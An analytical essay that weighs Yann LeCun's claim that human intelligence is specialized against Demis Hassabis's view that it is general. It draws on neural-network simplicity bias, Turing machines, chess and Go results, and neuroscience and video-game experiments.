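In a second experiment, Goldblum and colleagues tested whether assumptions suited to one kind of problem could work on others. They used convolutional networks, which are neural networks designed to find patterns among neighbouring pixels in images, and gave them data unrelated to images, such as records for predicting airline delays or clicks on a web page. They turned each column of a record into a pixel, so which pixels were neighbours had no meaning. The networks still did well, and a mathematical bound based only on the simplicity of their solutions explained most of that success. Wiring that suits one kind of problem can evidently leave a learner quite capable at others. This is a difficulty for LeCun, who helped to invent convolutional networks and in 2019 used the similar local wiring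 of the visual cortex as an example of specialization.

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) describes an experiment that can be compared with LeCun's count, because it uses Boolean functions small enough to study. The researchers took a network with seven on-off inputs and one on-off output. There are $2^{128}$ Boolean functions of seven inputs, or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. Without training the network, they set its internal numbers at random and looked at which function it computed, repeating this up to ten billion times. If all the functions had been equally likely, the same one would almost certainly never have come up twice. But some were far more likely than others, and all the likely ones were simple. When the researchers trained the network, it made more mistakes on new cases if the function it had to learn was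 complex.

So weighting all functions equally gives a poor picture of what even a random network tends to compute. However, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) reports that the preference for simple functions disappears in networks with fully chaotic settings, where every function becomes equally likely. A learner must be built the right way to have this preference, and LeCun could reasonably call that specialization. But this kind of specialization helps with cats, airline delays and number sequences alike, so it is very different from being good only at chess.

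LeCun could challenge the evidence from datasets, because researchers collect data when they expect to find a pattern, so their collections may reflect human taste more than the world. Most people can't see a pattern in a table of airline records, which suggests that the patterns extend beyond what is obvious to us, but somebody still thought the table was worth keeping. Experiments on artificial networks also don't directly show how brains learn. Goldblum and colleagues have shown that one learner can handle a wide range of the problems people give it, but it is harder to know how many structured problems people haven't thought of.

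People clearly cannot compute some simple functions. One example is whether the number of active fibres in your optic nerve is odd or even. A computer with access to the signals could answer this with a line of code, but nobody can tell by looking, and switching a single fibre on or off changes the answer. Artificial networks have similar limits. Goldblum and colleagues point out that transformers, the design behind today's language models, do a limited amount of computation on each input, which prevents them from carrying out many simple procedures that would work well.

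Examples of this kind are better evidence for LeCun's argument than the number of possible functions. A critic can't dismiss the odd-or-even question as a random table, and it uses the same million bits LeCun started with.

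## Whether people can recognize the problems they cannot solve

LeCun thinks people's intelligence feels general to them because they can't even think of most of the problems they can't solve. There are exceptions. For example, anyone can understand the question of whether an odd number of fibres in their optic nerve is active, though nobody can answer it by looking.

### The argument that generality is an illusion

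When Fridman objected in 2019 that the brain seems impressively good at adjusting to things, LeCun answered that this is "because we can't imagine tasks that are outside of our comprehension", according to the AI Podcast transcript.

1. People judge how general they are by the problems they can think of.
2. They can make some headway on nearly all of those problems.
3. There are a great many other problems that they can't think of and couldn't solve.
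4. Nobody notices failing at a problem they can't think of.
5. So people feel general, although they aren't.

To call the feeling of being general an illusion, LeCun has to show that there are problems people cannot conceive of. Without that claim, his argument shows only that the feeling is poor evidence of being general, since a mind that really was general would feel the same way. Hassabis based his case for generality on Turing machines and on what people have built, not on the feeling.

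Fridman had a simpler explanation, that people feel general because they can learn in so many different domains and combine what they learn. The plumber has this reason to feel general too, since she has learned calculus and chess as well as her trade. LeCun's explanation could also be true, but the feeling can be explained without it.

### The gas and its molecules

LeCun uses a gas as an example of something people fail to apprehend. Physicists describe a gas by its pressure, volume and temperature, and a simple law connects the three. Halving the volume at a constant temperature, for instance, doubles the pressure. But a mole of gas, which fills about 24 litres at room temperature, contains about 6 × 10²³ molecules. Each molecule's position and velocity take three numbers apiece, so a full description of the gas needs about 3.6 × 10²⁴ numbers.

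Entropy measures how much information the short description leaves out. For a mole of helium at room temperature, that is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ bits, or 22 bits per atom. (LeCun uses "heat" and "entropy" almost interchangeably in the interview, but heat is energy, and his argument depends only on the missing information.) He thinks it "very possible" that the molecules move with some strong structure that "we are just not wired to perceive". In his reply on X in December 2025, he extended the point to the whole universe. He regards most of its information as entropy that our minds can't comprehend.

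He is right that motion can look random and still have a hidden order. Suppose you open a valve and let a gas spread from one flask into a second, empty one. The molecules soon look mixed, but if you could exactly reverse every velocity, Newton's laws would take them all back into the first flask. Almost no other arrangement of the same molecules would do this. The physicist Josef Loschmidt described this kind of reversal in the 1870s. In 1950 Erwin Hahn did something similar with atomic nuclei. Their combined magnetic signal had faded as they fell out of step, and a radio pulse brought it back.

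So physicists have found structure of this kind, even though nobody can perceive it. There may be more, but it would have to make almost no difference to pressure or temperature, because physicists predict those very well by treating the molecules' arrangement as random.

Ignoring the molecules isn't obviously a failure, since predicting how far a piston will move requires the pressure but not the position of each molecule. LeCun puts this kind of selection at the centre of intelligence. On the 2025 podcast, as The Decoder reported, he took physics as his model and asked, "What should I represent about reality to be able to make predictive models?" By that standard, describing a gas with three numbers instead of 10²⁴ is a mark of high intelligence.

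### Einstein on comprehensibility

In the same reply on X, LeCun quoted Albert Einstein's remark that the most incomprehensible thing about the world is that it is comprehensible. LeCun finds it incredible that, of all the ways the world could be organized, people can understand even a small part.

The popular wording of Einstein's remark is a paraphrase. In *Physics & reality* (1936), he wrote that "the eternal mystery of the world is its comprehensibility". He explained that he meant the word in "its most modest sense", that people can use concepts to put their sense impressions into some sort of order. This gives LeCun some support, because Einstein was writing only about the world of sense experience. But he didn't say that the comprehensible part is small.

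His amazement also poses a problem for LeCun's count of possible functions, because a world picked at random from all possible worlds would almost certainly make no sense to anyone.

### Structure that looks like noise

Cryptography offers a more precise example than the gas. A pseudorandom generator is a procedure that stretches a short random string, called the seed, into a much longer one that looks random. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give the standard definition, which in slightly simplified form requires that for every efficient test $D$,

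$$\left| \Pr_{s}[D(G(s)) = 1] - \Pr_{u}[D(u) = 1] \right| < \text{negl}(k)$$

- $s$ is the seed, made up of $k$ random bits, and $G(s)$ is the longer string that the generator computes from it.
- $u$ is a truly random string of the same length as $G(s)$.
- $D$ is a test that reads a string and answers 1 or 0. "Efficient" means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $k$.
- $\Pr$ is the probability that the test answers 1, for a random choice of $s$ or $u$.
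- $\text{negl}(k)$ is a quantity that shrinks faster than 1 divided by any power of $k$, so with a long enough seed it is close to nothing.

No quick test can tell the generator's output from coin tosses appreciably better than guessing, so no quick method can predict the next bit appreciably better than a coin flip.

One way to build a generator is to encrypt the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, using the seed as the key. Suppose someone fills in the plumber's million-row table this way, using a 256-bit seed and taking one bit of each encrypted number as the yes or no for that row. A few pages of instructions and the seed now determine the whole table. Anyone with the seed can work out any row at once, but to the plumber, who doesn't have it, the table looks exactly like the old one.

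Finzi and colleagues measure how much of a string looks random to an observer with limited computing time, and how much structure that observer could learn from it. They prove that for such a generator's output, the apparent randomness is within a few bits of the maximum and the learnable structure is close to zero. The table therefore looks to the plumber as if it had about a million bits of uncertainty, although it has only 256.

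This strengthens LeCun's case in one respect. People do no better with the encrypted table than with a table of real coin tosses, yet Legg and Hutter's score gives the encrypted table enormously more weight because it has a short description.

A good pseudorandom generator defeats any efficient observer, however the observer is built, so we can't learn anything about the wiring of human brains from a person's failure to see the structure in its output. The security of these generators rests on the conjecture that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. People also invented the generators, and can explain exactly what kind of structure they are failing to see.

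### Conceiving of a problem and solving it

LeCun's explanation holds only if people can neither solve most problems nor think of them. It is much easier to show that people can't solve most problems than that they can't think of them.

Mathematicians have often understood a problem for decades without being able to solve it. The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and a famous problem is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can ever break down. In *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, Mukunda (2026) writes that this problem stumped the greatest mathematicians from the 1930s until OpenAI's models solved it in 88 hours. People can even prove that a problem has no general solution. Turing showed in 1936 that no program can work out, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop.

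LeCun's own examples also count against the claim that people cannot think of the problems they cannot solve. He says people are bad at chess and arithmetic, but people already know this, and they use calculators because they are bad at arithmetic. His count of Boolean functions describes in one line a vast class of problems that no brain could solve, which he could not have done if people were unable to think of such problems.

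He could answer that naming a class is different from thinking of its members. A theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, which Finzi and colleagues discuss, illustrates the difference. Mathematicians know that nearly all long strings of bits are patternless. But any given system of mathematical proof has a limit, often no more than a few thousand bits, and it can't prove that any particular string's shortest description is longer than that. Mathematicians therefore can't certify that any particular long string is patternless.

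So nobody could prove that the plumber's original table, or a complete record of the gas, has no hidden pattern. This lets LeCun say that there might be one, but it doesn't justify assuming that there is.

The answer also proves less than he needs. People might never think of a problem they could understand, because there are too many problems and too little time. For example, nobody will ever think of most thousand-digit numbers individually, but a schoolchild with enough patience can add any two you write down.

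### Instruments, mathematics and other people

Philosophers argued about this long before LeCun. In 1983 Jerry Fodor wrote that for any mind with a definite structure, evolved or not, there are bound to be thoughts it is "unequipped to think". Colin McGinn later called this cognitive closure, and argued that people cannot grasp the explanation of consciousness.

Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) reply in *The end of science?* that such arguments consider only a single brain working without help. People can't see X-rays, but they can see X-ray film. No climate scientist could model the atmosphere in her head, but she can model it with mathematics, computers and colleagues. *The end of science?* describes imaginary alien anthropologists who visit the earth 40,000 years ago and report that humans will never understand curved space-time, because nothing in their surroundings has prepared them for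 it. The aliens would have been right about the surroundings, but humans now understand curved space-time even though their biology has hardly changed since.

People can have an accurate theory of something without being able to picture it. Mathematicians can calculate how many edges a four-dimensional cube has, though it's doubtful that any of them can visualize one. LeCun moves from what people are "not wired to perceive" to what they can't comprehend, but mathematicians can comprehend a four-dimensional cube without being wired to perceive it.

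Boudry and colleagues don't claim that people will understand everything. If there is a limit, they expect science to slow gradually, with each advance taking more effort than the last, rather than stop abruptly. They think the pessimist must show that no possible combination of tools would help. McGinn names a specific problem that others can work on. LeCun mostly doesn't, which makes his claim harder both to refute and to support.

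### Could anything count against the claim?

It's hard to see what would refute the claim that unthinkable problems exist. If someone described a problem that people had never thought of before, LeCun could say it must have been within their reach all along, and if nobody did, he could say he had predicted that.

LeCun's claim that there are problems people cannot recognize could be true even if nobody can give an example. There are surely sentences that nobody will ever say, although nobody can quote one without saying it. We know they exist because we know how sentences are made and how few of them people have time to say. LeCun needs similar indirect evidence that such problems exist.

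The best argument I know of that people can't recognize all the problems they can't solve comes from David Wolpert, who also proved the no-free-lunch theorem with Macready. In *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, Wolpert (2022) points out that other species lack concepts we have. A dog has no concept of prime numbers and doesn't know that it lacks one. It would be a strange coincidence if we were the first species to lack no concepts. Science may look so successful to us only because we judge it by the questions we are able to ask.

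Wolpert also replies that instruments may enlarge the abilities people already have without adding new kinds. An X-ray machine, for example, makes a picture, and people could already look at pictures. He calls human language "horribly limited" and asks whether mathematics, which people ultimately formulate in language, is limited as well.

I think this makes it likely that there are problems people can't conceive of. But the comparison with dogs is weaker than it looks, because people reached the idea of curved space-time by writing things down and building on the work of earlier generations, which dogs don't do. The comparison also doesn't show how many problems people can't conceive of, and LeCun's claim that people are "ridiculously specialized" is true only if there are a huge number of them.

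A narrower version of his claim can be tested. If the world contains structure that people aren't wired to grasp, a machine with different wiring might find some of it. The claim would gain support if a machine predicted data that people had taken for noise, using a method they couldn't follow even with patient explanation. The Navier-Stokes solution doesn't qualify, because people had posed the problem. If machines search widely for decades and find only patterns that people can learn to understand, that would count against LeCun, though he could reply that the machines had inherited human blind spots.

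## Whether unlimited time and memory would make people general

Hassabis's comparison of the brain with a Turing machine depends on unlimited time and memory, which real people don't have. The limits of what people can imagine don't affect the comparison, because someone can carry out a computation without understanding it.

### What a Turing machine is

In 1936 Turing reduced the work of a clerk doing calculations to its bare essentials. His imaginary machine has a tape divided into squares, with as many squares as the job needs, and each square is blank or holds a symbol. The machine looks at one square at a time. It is always in one of a fixed number of states, which serve as its short-term memory. A table of rules determines every step:

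$$\delta(q, s) = (q', s', d)$$

- $q$ is the machine's present state, and $s$ is the symbol in the square it is looking at.
- $q'$ is the state it enters next, $s'$ is the symbol it writes in place of $s$, and $d$ is the direction, left or right, in which it moves one square.
- $\delta$ is the table, with one entry for each combination of state and symbol.

A very simple Turing machine can answer the odd-or-even question about the optic nerve if the signal is on the tape as a row of 0s and 1s. The machine starts at the left end in the state "Even" and doesn't change any symbols.

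| State | Symbol | What the machine does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Even | 0 | Moves right, stays in Even |
| Even | 1 | Moves right, switches to Odd |
| Odd | 0 | Moves right, stays in Odd |
| Odd | 1 | Moves right, switches to Even |
| Either | Blank | Stops, and its state is the answer |

If someone printed the million digits on a strip of paper, the plumber could follow these rules with her finger. At one digit a second, she would finish in under twelve days.

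That machine does only one job, but Turing showed that a single machine, called a universal machine, can do the job of any other. You write the other machine's table in code on the universal machine's tape, followed by the input, and the universal machine works out step by step what the other would do. Anything that can imitate every Turing machine, given unlimited time and memory, is Turing complete. Ordinary computers qualify, except that their memory is finite.

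A Turing-complete machine can be simple. In 2009 Turlough Neary and Damien Woods published a universal machine with 15 states and two symbols, so its table has at most 30 entries, and a patient person could learn it in an afternoon. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, a human being can work through a program's instructions "without exercising any insight, intuition, or ingenuity". The thesis is that Turing machines can do anything that is purely mechanical in this sense. Nobody can prove it, because "purely mechanical" is an informal idea, but nobody has found an exception.

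### Whether brains and language models qualify

Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that brains are Turing complete, though LeCun had granted that a person with endless pens and paper would be. These positions are compatible, because a brain alone has a limited number of possible states and so can't keep track of an arbitrarily long calculation without something like paper to store it. A laptop has the same limit, but people call laptops Turing complete on the understanding that someone could always add memory.

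Human error is a less serious problem than it looks. If the plumber slips once in every thousand steps, her chance of completing a million steps without a mistake is less than 1 in $10^{434}$. But if she does each step five times and uses the majority result, and her slips are independent, she has about a 99% chance of getting all million steps right.

Some philosophers deny that the brain is a computer at all. Simon (2024) describes and rejects one such argument, by Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*. They point out that people cope with many complex systems that no computer can model adequately. They argue that if brains were computers, coping would require modelling at least some of those systems, so brains must be doing something else. Even if Landgrebe and Smith were right, a person could still follow a table of 30 rules. Their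 argument would therefore not refute Hassabis's claim about what people can compute, although "approximate Turing machine" would be a poor description of how people think.

Hassabis said that AI foundation models are also approximate Turing machines, and there is now direct evidence for this. In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) used a Lag system, a simple kind of computer that reads the first few symbols of a string, adds one or two symbols to the end according to a rule, and moves along. They showed that 2,027 such rules are enough to imitate a universal Turing machine, then found a single prompt that made Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro apply every rule correctly. In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) cut the number of rules to 1,857 and did the same with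 Meta's Llama 4.

Lewandowski and his co-authors then tried untrained networks, whose internal numbers were still random. They trained only a codebook, which turned each symbol into an input for the network and its output back into symbols. Above a certain size, these networks also applied all 1,857 rules. So training doesn't make a language model Turing complete. Lewandowski and his co-authors say training improves "programmability", meaning how easily someone can get the model to do the computation they want.

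This is good evidence for Hassabis's premise, but it casts doubt on the conclusion he draws from it. An untrained network can't answer a question or finish a sentence, yet it is as Turing complete as Gemini. If Turing completeness were enough to make a system general, we would learn almost nothing about a system's intelligence from knowing that it was general.

### Running any program and learning any task

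Hassabis could reply that he said a general architecture can *learn* anything computable, which is much harder than carrying out a program someone else has written. The plumber can follow the odd-or-even rules because somebody gave them to her. To learn the task from data, she would have to work out the rule herself from many strips of digits marked "odd" or "even".

Taken literally, Hassabis's claim about learning is false. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) describes a predictor as universally reliable if it eventually makes the correct predictions on every computable pattern. Four years before he co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, gave a short proof that no program can do this. He allowed the program unlimited time, storage and data. It sees a sequence of 0s and 1s, one symbol at a time, and guesses the next. It has learned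 the sequence if, after some point, it never guesses wrong again. But for any such program $p$, there is a sequence defined by

$$x_{n+1} = 1 - p(x_1 x_2 \ldots x_n)$$

where $p(x_1 x_2 \ldots x_n)$ is the program's guess after seeing the first $n$ symbols. Each symbol in the sequence is the opposite of the guess, so the program is wrong every time, forever. The sequence is computable, because anyone can produce it by running $p$ and reversing its answers. Guessing at random doesn't help much. The sequence can always take whichever symbol the program is less likely to guess, which leaves the program doing no better than a coin toss.

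If the brain works like a Turing machine, this applies to people as well, so there must be some computable sequence that the plumber could study forever without learning it. Hassabis could count the program that generates the sequence as part of the plumber's data, but then she would be following instructions again.

Ray Solomonoff devised a mathematical method that learns every computable sequence, but no computer can run it. A program can learn every sequence up to a certain complexity. Legg showed that such a program must be about as complex as the most complex of those sequences, so no simple program can learn a wide enough range.

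This result doesn't show that people are narrow, because the sequence that defeats a learner is made for that particular learner. A different learner might find the same sequence easy. Hassabis only needs to weaken his claim from "anything computable" to "a very wide range of computable things", but how wide that range is can't be determined from Turing's theory.

### What a person can do in a lifetime

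LeCun's reply that efficiency is what counts has a forerunner in philosophy. In *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, Cherniak (1988) objected to theories of the mind that assume people have "God's brain", with no limits on what it can do.

A fast chess program can examine about 100 million positions in a second. The plumber, examining one position a second without sleeping, would need three years and two months to examine that many. If the program spent one second on each move, she would need about 127 years to work through its side of a 40-move game by hand. Both figures are too low for modern programs, which do thousands of multiplications to judge one position.

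Turing once carried out a chess program by hand. He and the economist David Champernowne wrote the program, Turochamp, which played its first game in 1948, according to the University of Auckland's *Alan Turing*. In a 1952 game against a colleague, Turing took about half an hour to work out each of the program's moves with pencil and paper, and the program lost. He would have played faster, and probably better, if he had chosen the moves himself.

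Chess has roughly $10^{44}$ to $10^{45}$ legal positions, so with unlimited time the plumber could in principle work out the best move in every one and play better than any existing program. Carlsen could do the same, and so could a child who had learned the universal machine's 30 rules. Judged by what they could do in principle, all three are equally good at chess. But Hassabis admires Carlsen for what he can do with finite memory and limited time, which is the efficiency that LeCun says matters.

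LeCun is right that efficiency belongs in any useful idea of intelligence. His claim that people are inefficient at most computations is also true, but like his count of functions, it applies to every machine. In 1949 the engineer Claude Shannon proved that nearly all Boolean functions with many inputs need enormous circuits. A typical function of 100 inputs needs about $10^{28}$ components. To show that people are specialized, LeCun therefore needs examples of tasks that people do badly and some machine does well, and his favourites are chess and Go.

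### Chess

Chess ratings predict results. If one player has a rating $D$ points lower than the other, the weaker player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{D/400}}$$

Carlsen ended 2025 with a rating of 2,840. The best chess programs, such as Stockfish, have ratings above 3,600 on lists that rank programs against each other. With a gap of 800 points, Carlsen could expect to score about one point in a hundred games. The comparison is rough, because programs rarely play people and the two sets of ratings aren't on quite the same scale, but nobody thinks Carlsen would win a match.

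When LeCun blamed people's poor chess on a lack of memory, he was talking about "breadth-first tree exploration", The Decoder reported. This means looking at every possible move, then every possible reply, and so on. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so looking five moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, involves more than 50 million positions. People can't hold that many in their heads. Stockfish instead mostly follows one line of play to its end, backs up and tries the next, which takes little memory, and Stockfish's big advantage over people is speed.

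Playing chess well depends on knowing which moves to consider as well as on speed. In 2018 DeepMind reported that its program AlphaZero had beaten Stockfish while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second. AlphaZero had learned which moves were worth considering by playing against itself. Strong human players also rely on this knowledge. Carlsen can look at only a tiny number of positions, but he plays far better than the programs of the 1970s, which looked at thousands.

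Goldfeder and colleagues say that Carlsen "is not objectively good at chess" and that writing a program much stronger than him isn't particularly difficult. It isn't difficult now, but programmers needed almost fifty years after Turochamp to build a computer that could beat a world champion in a match. "Objectively" is also a strange word here, because chess ratings only compare players with one another. A decent club player might have a rating of 1,600, which would put Carlsen further above the club player than Stockfish is above Carlsen. Goldfeder and colleagues are right that being the best human at something doesn't show you are near the limit of what is possible, but falling short of that limit doesn't make you bad at it.

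### Go

LeCun has said that the best human Go players would need a handicap of eight or nine stones against the top programs. In a handicap game, the weaker player puts extra stones on the board before play begins. Nine stones is a large handicap, about what a professional might give a keen amateur.

Professionals' results against strong programs don't support a handicap as high as eight or nine stones. AlphaGo, another DeepMind program, beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, 3–0 in 2017 without a handicap. In January 2018 Ke lost to Tencent's program Fine Art with a two-stone handicap. Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players of the previous generation, played a farewell match against the Korean program HanDol in December 2019. He won one of the two games he played with a two-stone handicap and lost the game without one. These few games suggest a gap of two or three stones between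 professionals and the programs of that time. Programs have improved since, and a perfect player would be stronger still, so the gap between people and perfect play might be larger, but nobody has measured it and the figure of eight or nine stones is a guess.

The programs also have strange weaknesses, even though they can be far better than people at Go in general. Researchers trained a program to look for flaws in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, and discovered that KataGo misjudges large groups of stones that form a ring. One of the researchers, the amateur player Kellin Pelrine, learned to exploit this and beat a version of KataGo in 14 games out of 15, without help from a computer while he played.

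### Inventing the game

Hassabis, whom ChessBase's *Hassabis on chess and AI* (2026) calls a very strong chess player, doesn't dispute that machines play better than people. He argues that a mind built only for hunting, gathering and a few other survival tasks wouldn't have produced chess, science or aeroplanes.

Chess is the weakest of these examples. People designed the game and changed its rules over the centuries until they enjoyed it, so it was bound to suit human minds. The 747 is much better evidence, because people couldn't change how air behaves to suit themselves. The engineers had to learn things that no hunter-gatherer needed to know, and the aeroplane would have crashed if they had got them wrong.

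LeCun can agree that Stockfish will never invent a game and reply that this only shows Stockfish is even more specialized than people are. That seems right, and it is compatible with Hassabis's main point. People have a surprisingly wide range for an animal with their history, even if that range is a small part of what is possible.

### Do tools count?

No single brain could design a 747. Thousands of people worked on it, using drawings, wind tunnels and several centuries of physics. When Hassabis cites aeroplanes as evidence that brains are general, he credits brains with something that brains, writing and institutions did together. His Turing machine argument also relies on something outside the brain, because it works only if a person has a large supply of paper.

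LeCun, by contrast, means people without computers or calculators when he says people are bad at chess and arithmetic. But people made those tools, and a plumber using a chess program on her phone can beat Magnus Carlsen.

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that tools can be part of a person's mind. They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease, who writes down in a notebook what other people would remember. They said that when Otto looks up a museum's address, the notebook does the job of memory and should count as memory. The plumber's paper is much like Otto's notebook, and she decides what to write and carries out every step herself.

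Her phone is different because when it plays chess for her, she only moves the pieces. People did contribute in the early days of such partnerships. In 2005 two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament against grandmasters who also had computers, partly because they were good at deciding when to trust which program. But if anything people have built counts as part of them, AlphaZero's victories are human achievements, and it no longer makes sense to ask whether AI has reached human level. A sensible rule might be to count a tool as part of a person when the person still has to do the thinking, though many cases, such as a scientist using statistical software, would fall in between.

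The same rule about tools should apply to both sides. If tools count, LeCun can no longer cite chess and arithmetic as examples of human weakness. He is left with problems that no civilization could solve, and no machine could solve those either. Hassabis then has a strong case that humanity is general, but it doesn't directly follow that the brain is. If tools don't count, LeCun keeps his examples, and Hassabis can't cite unlimited paper or the 747. He can still point out that the plumber is able to learn chess at all, even without tools.

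## How far biology and upbringing limit what people can learn

Chess is a difficult case for LeCun's argument, because human survival never depended on it. He accepts that the plumber can learn it, but thinks people learn well only when a task is close to the ones evolution prepared them for. In the February paper, Goldfeder and colleagues write that evolution honed people for survival in the physical world, and LeCun said on the podcast that people are also very good at dealing with one another. Goldfeder and colleagues add that there are many tasks outside that range at which people are "simply incapable" of reaching a high level.

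Experiments can test this claim, unlike the count of possible functions. But once people have learned something, it's easy to say that it must have been close to an ancestral task. Calculus, for example, could be called an extension of judging how fast an animal is running. If "close" only means "learnable", the claim is true whatever people learn. So the useful evidence comes from tasks that somebody has already named as beyond human nature, and from experiments that take away the help people normally have.

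### Why walking is easy and chess is hard

Goldfeder and colleagues rely on Moravec's paradox, which LeCun also likes to cite. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make a computer match an adult on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He argued that natural selection has refined seeing and moving over hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is very recent. Picking up a cup feels easier than long division because much of the brain works on the movement without our noticing, whereas we do division with parts of the brain that evolved for other purposes.

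The paradox shows that how hard a task feels is a poor guide to how much computation it needs. It also suggests that people inherit a lot of machinery for seeing and moving. But it compares what is hard for people with what is hard for machines, and doesn't show how many things people can learn, so Goldfeder and colleagues are wrong to say it "clearly illustrates the illusion of our generality". The plumber, for example, has learned both walking and calculus, though she finds walking much easier.

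The pattern is also less regular than the famous examples suggest. Adding two and three is easy for both people and computers, and forecasting the weather two months ahead is hard for both, but people don't cite these cases because they aren't paradoxical. How hard a task is for machines also depends on how people build them, so it can change in ways that human evolution can't explain. For decades, programmers tried and failed to write rules by hand for recognizing objects in photographs. The task became routine within a few years of 2012, when neural networks began learning it from very large collections of examples.

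### Scrambling the optic nerve

LeCun made a more direct argument in his 2019 interview with Fridman. According to the AI Podcast transcript, he imagined cutting an infant's optic nerve and inserting a device that connects its million fibres to the brain in a random order. The order stays fixed, so no information is lost, but every point of the picture arrives in the wrong place. LeCun said there is "no way in hell" that the child would learn to see as well as other people, and he described this limit as specialization. Points that are side by side in the world would end up far apart in the visual cortex, where cells connect mainly with their neighbours.

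LeCun is probably right about the child, although nobody will ever run the experiment. But a computer can learn to sort out such a scramble. In 2007 Nicolas Le Roux, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues gave a program images whose pixels they had shuffled, using the same shuffle for every image. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness, so the program could work out which ones were close together. About a thousand images were enough to recover the rough positions of about a thousand pixels. The scrambled nerve therefore seems to have a simple hidden order that a machine can find and a human visual cortex can't, which makes it much better evidence for LeCun's argument than a random table.

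The scramble has to be random. Turning a picture upside down also rearranges its points, but it leaves neighbours next to each other, and people adapt to it. In the 1890s the psychologist George Stratton wore a lens that inverted his view, and after about a week he could get around fairly easily. Some animals cannot adapt this way. In the 1940s the biologist Roger Sperry rotated the eyes of frogs, and they kept striking at flies in the wrong direction for as long as he observed them.

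The local wiring LeCun points to in the visual cortex relies on the assumption that neighbouring points in a scene usually belong to the same object. That assumption works almost everywhere people go. It also suits any other creature that lives among solid objects, such as a dog or an octopus, so it isn't a bias peculiar to humans.

### Rewired brains

A brain's wiring also depends partly on the signals it receives. If surgeons remove the normal input to a newborn ferret's auditory thalamus, a relay station for hearing, fibres from the eye grow into it instead. The part of the cortex that would have handled sound then receives signals from the eye. In *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000) found that cells in the auditory cortex of ferrets raised this way responded to edges at particular angles as selectively as cells in the visual cortex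 do.

The cells were arranged in a less orderly way than in the visual cortex. In both places, cells that prefer the same angle cluster together, and the clusters meet at points called pinwheels. The rewired cortex had about 1.1 pinwheels per square millimetre, compared with 4.5 in normal visual cortex. Sharma and colleagues also traced the sideways connections from a single spot in the rewired cortex and found about 12 separate patches of connected cells, the same as in visual cortex, compared with about four in normal auditory cortex.

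The same laboratory tested whether ferrets could see with this part of the brain. The animals had learned to go to one spout when they saw a light and to another when they heard a sound. When a light appeared where only the rewired pathway could detect it, they behaved as though they had seen it rather than heard it. They could also tell coarse stripes from finer ones, but their vision was less sharp than normal.

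So a piece of cortex can take on a job it would never normally do. This still doesn't test LeCun's scramble, because the fibres from the eye weren't in random order. They mapped the visual scene onto the auditory cortex, with neighbouring points close together. LeCun also said only that the child would see less well, as the ferrets did through the rewired pathway. But normal auditory cortex maps pitch along only one dimension, and the ferrets' map of the scene had two. Some of its order probably came from the signals themselves, which makes it a little less certain that a scrambled infant brain couldn't sort itself out at all.

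Experience can also limit what people can learn, particularly if it comes late. The neuroscientist Pawan Sinha has followed children in India who were born with cataracts and did not have surgery until years later. They learned to recognize objects and faces, but most never saw fine detail as well as other children. Their genes would have allowed normal sight, so this limit comes from their childhood experience.

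### Playing without the usual clues

Researchers can take away people's assumptions more humanely with a video game. For *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) built a simple game in which players climb ladders, avoid spikes and monsters, pick up a key and reach a door. They told players only to use the arrow keys and finish as quickly as possible. They then changed how things looked or behaved, but kept the route to the door the same, and recruited 120 new players for each version.

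| Version of the game | Average time to finish |
| --- | --- |
| Original | 1.8 minutes |
| Screen on its side, so things fall sideways | About 3 minutes |
| Arrow keys reversed | About 3 minutes |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 minutes |
| Objects shown as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 minutes |
| Empty space filled with patterns like those on ladders and platforms | 4.7 minutes |
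| Misleading pictures, such as coins and ice cream for dangers | 6.1 minutes |
| Every platform and ladder looks different | 7.6 minutes |
| Decoy blocks hide where the objects are | 7.7 minutes |
| All visual clues about objects removed | 20 minutes |

In the last version, players died 40 times on average, compared with about three in the original, and wandered almost at random. So many gave up that Dubey and colleagues raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. Many who finished said they could do it only by memorizing the screen. The researchers also built a version that added reversed gravity and scrambled keys. They could hardly finish it themselves, although they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

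People might have slowed down because the screen looked harder, even if their assumptions were unaffected. To check, Dubey and colleagues gave smaller versions of the game to a program that learned by trial and error. Removing most of the clues made no significant difference to the program. It slowed down only when similar things no longer looked alike, and then it needed almost twice as many moves. The program used a convolutional network, which has a built-in assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears.

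This strongly supports LeCun's view that people learn quickly because they start with suitable assumptions. But the assumptions that mattered most were very broad. People did worst when they couldn't tell which things stood out, or when they could no longer expect things that looked alike to behave alike. Those assumptions help with plumbing, chemistry and cooking as well as with video games. Other clues relied on knowledge that didn't come from evolution, such as the fact that keys open doors, which a hunter-gatherer from 40,000 years ago would have had to learn.

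Even without clues, people learned quickly compared with the program. In a simpler game, players finished in under a minute using about 3,000 moves, while the program needed about 4 million. At the players' pace, 20 minutes of play is roughly 60,000 moves, and that was in a larger game that such programs couldn't solve at all. Newer programs learn much faster, so the gap is no longer good evidence about machines. The players' results do show that people can make progress when most of their visual assumptions fail, though they still knew what falling was and probably guessed that the game had a goal.

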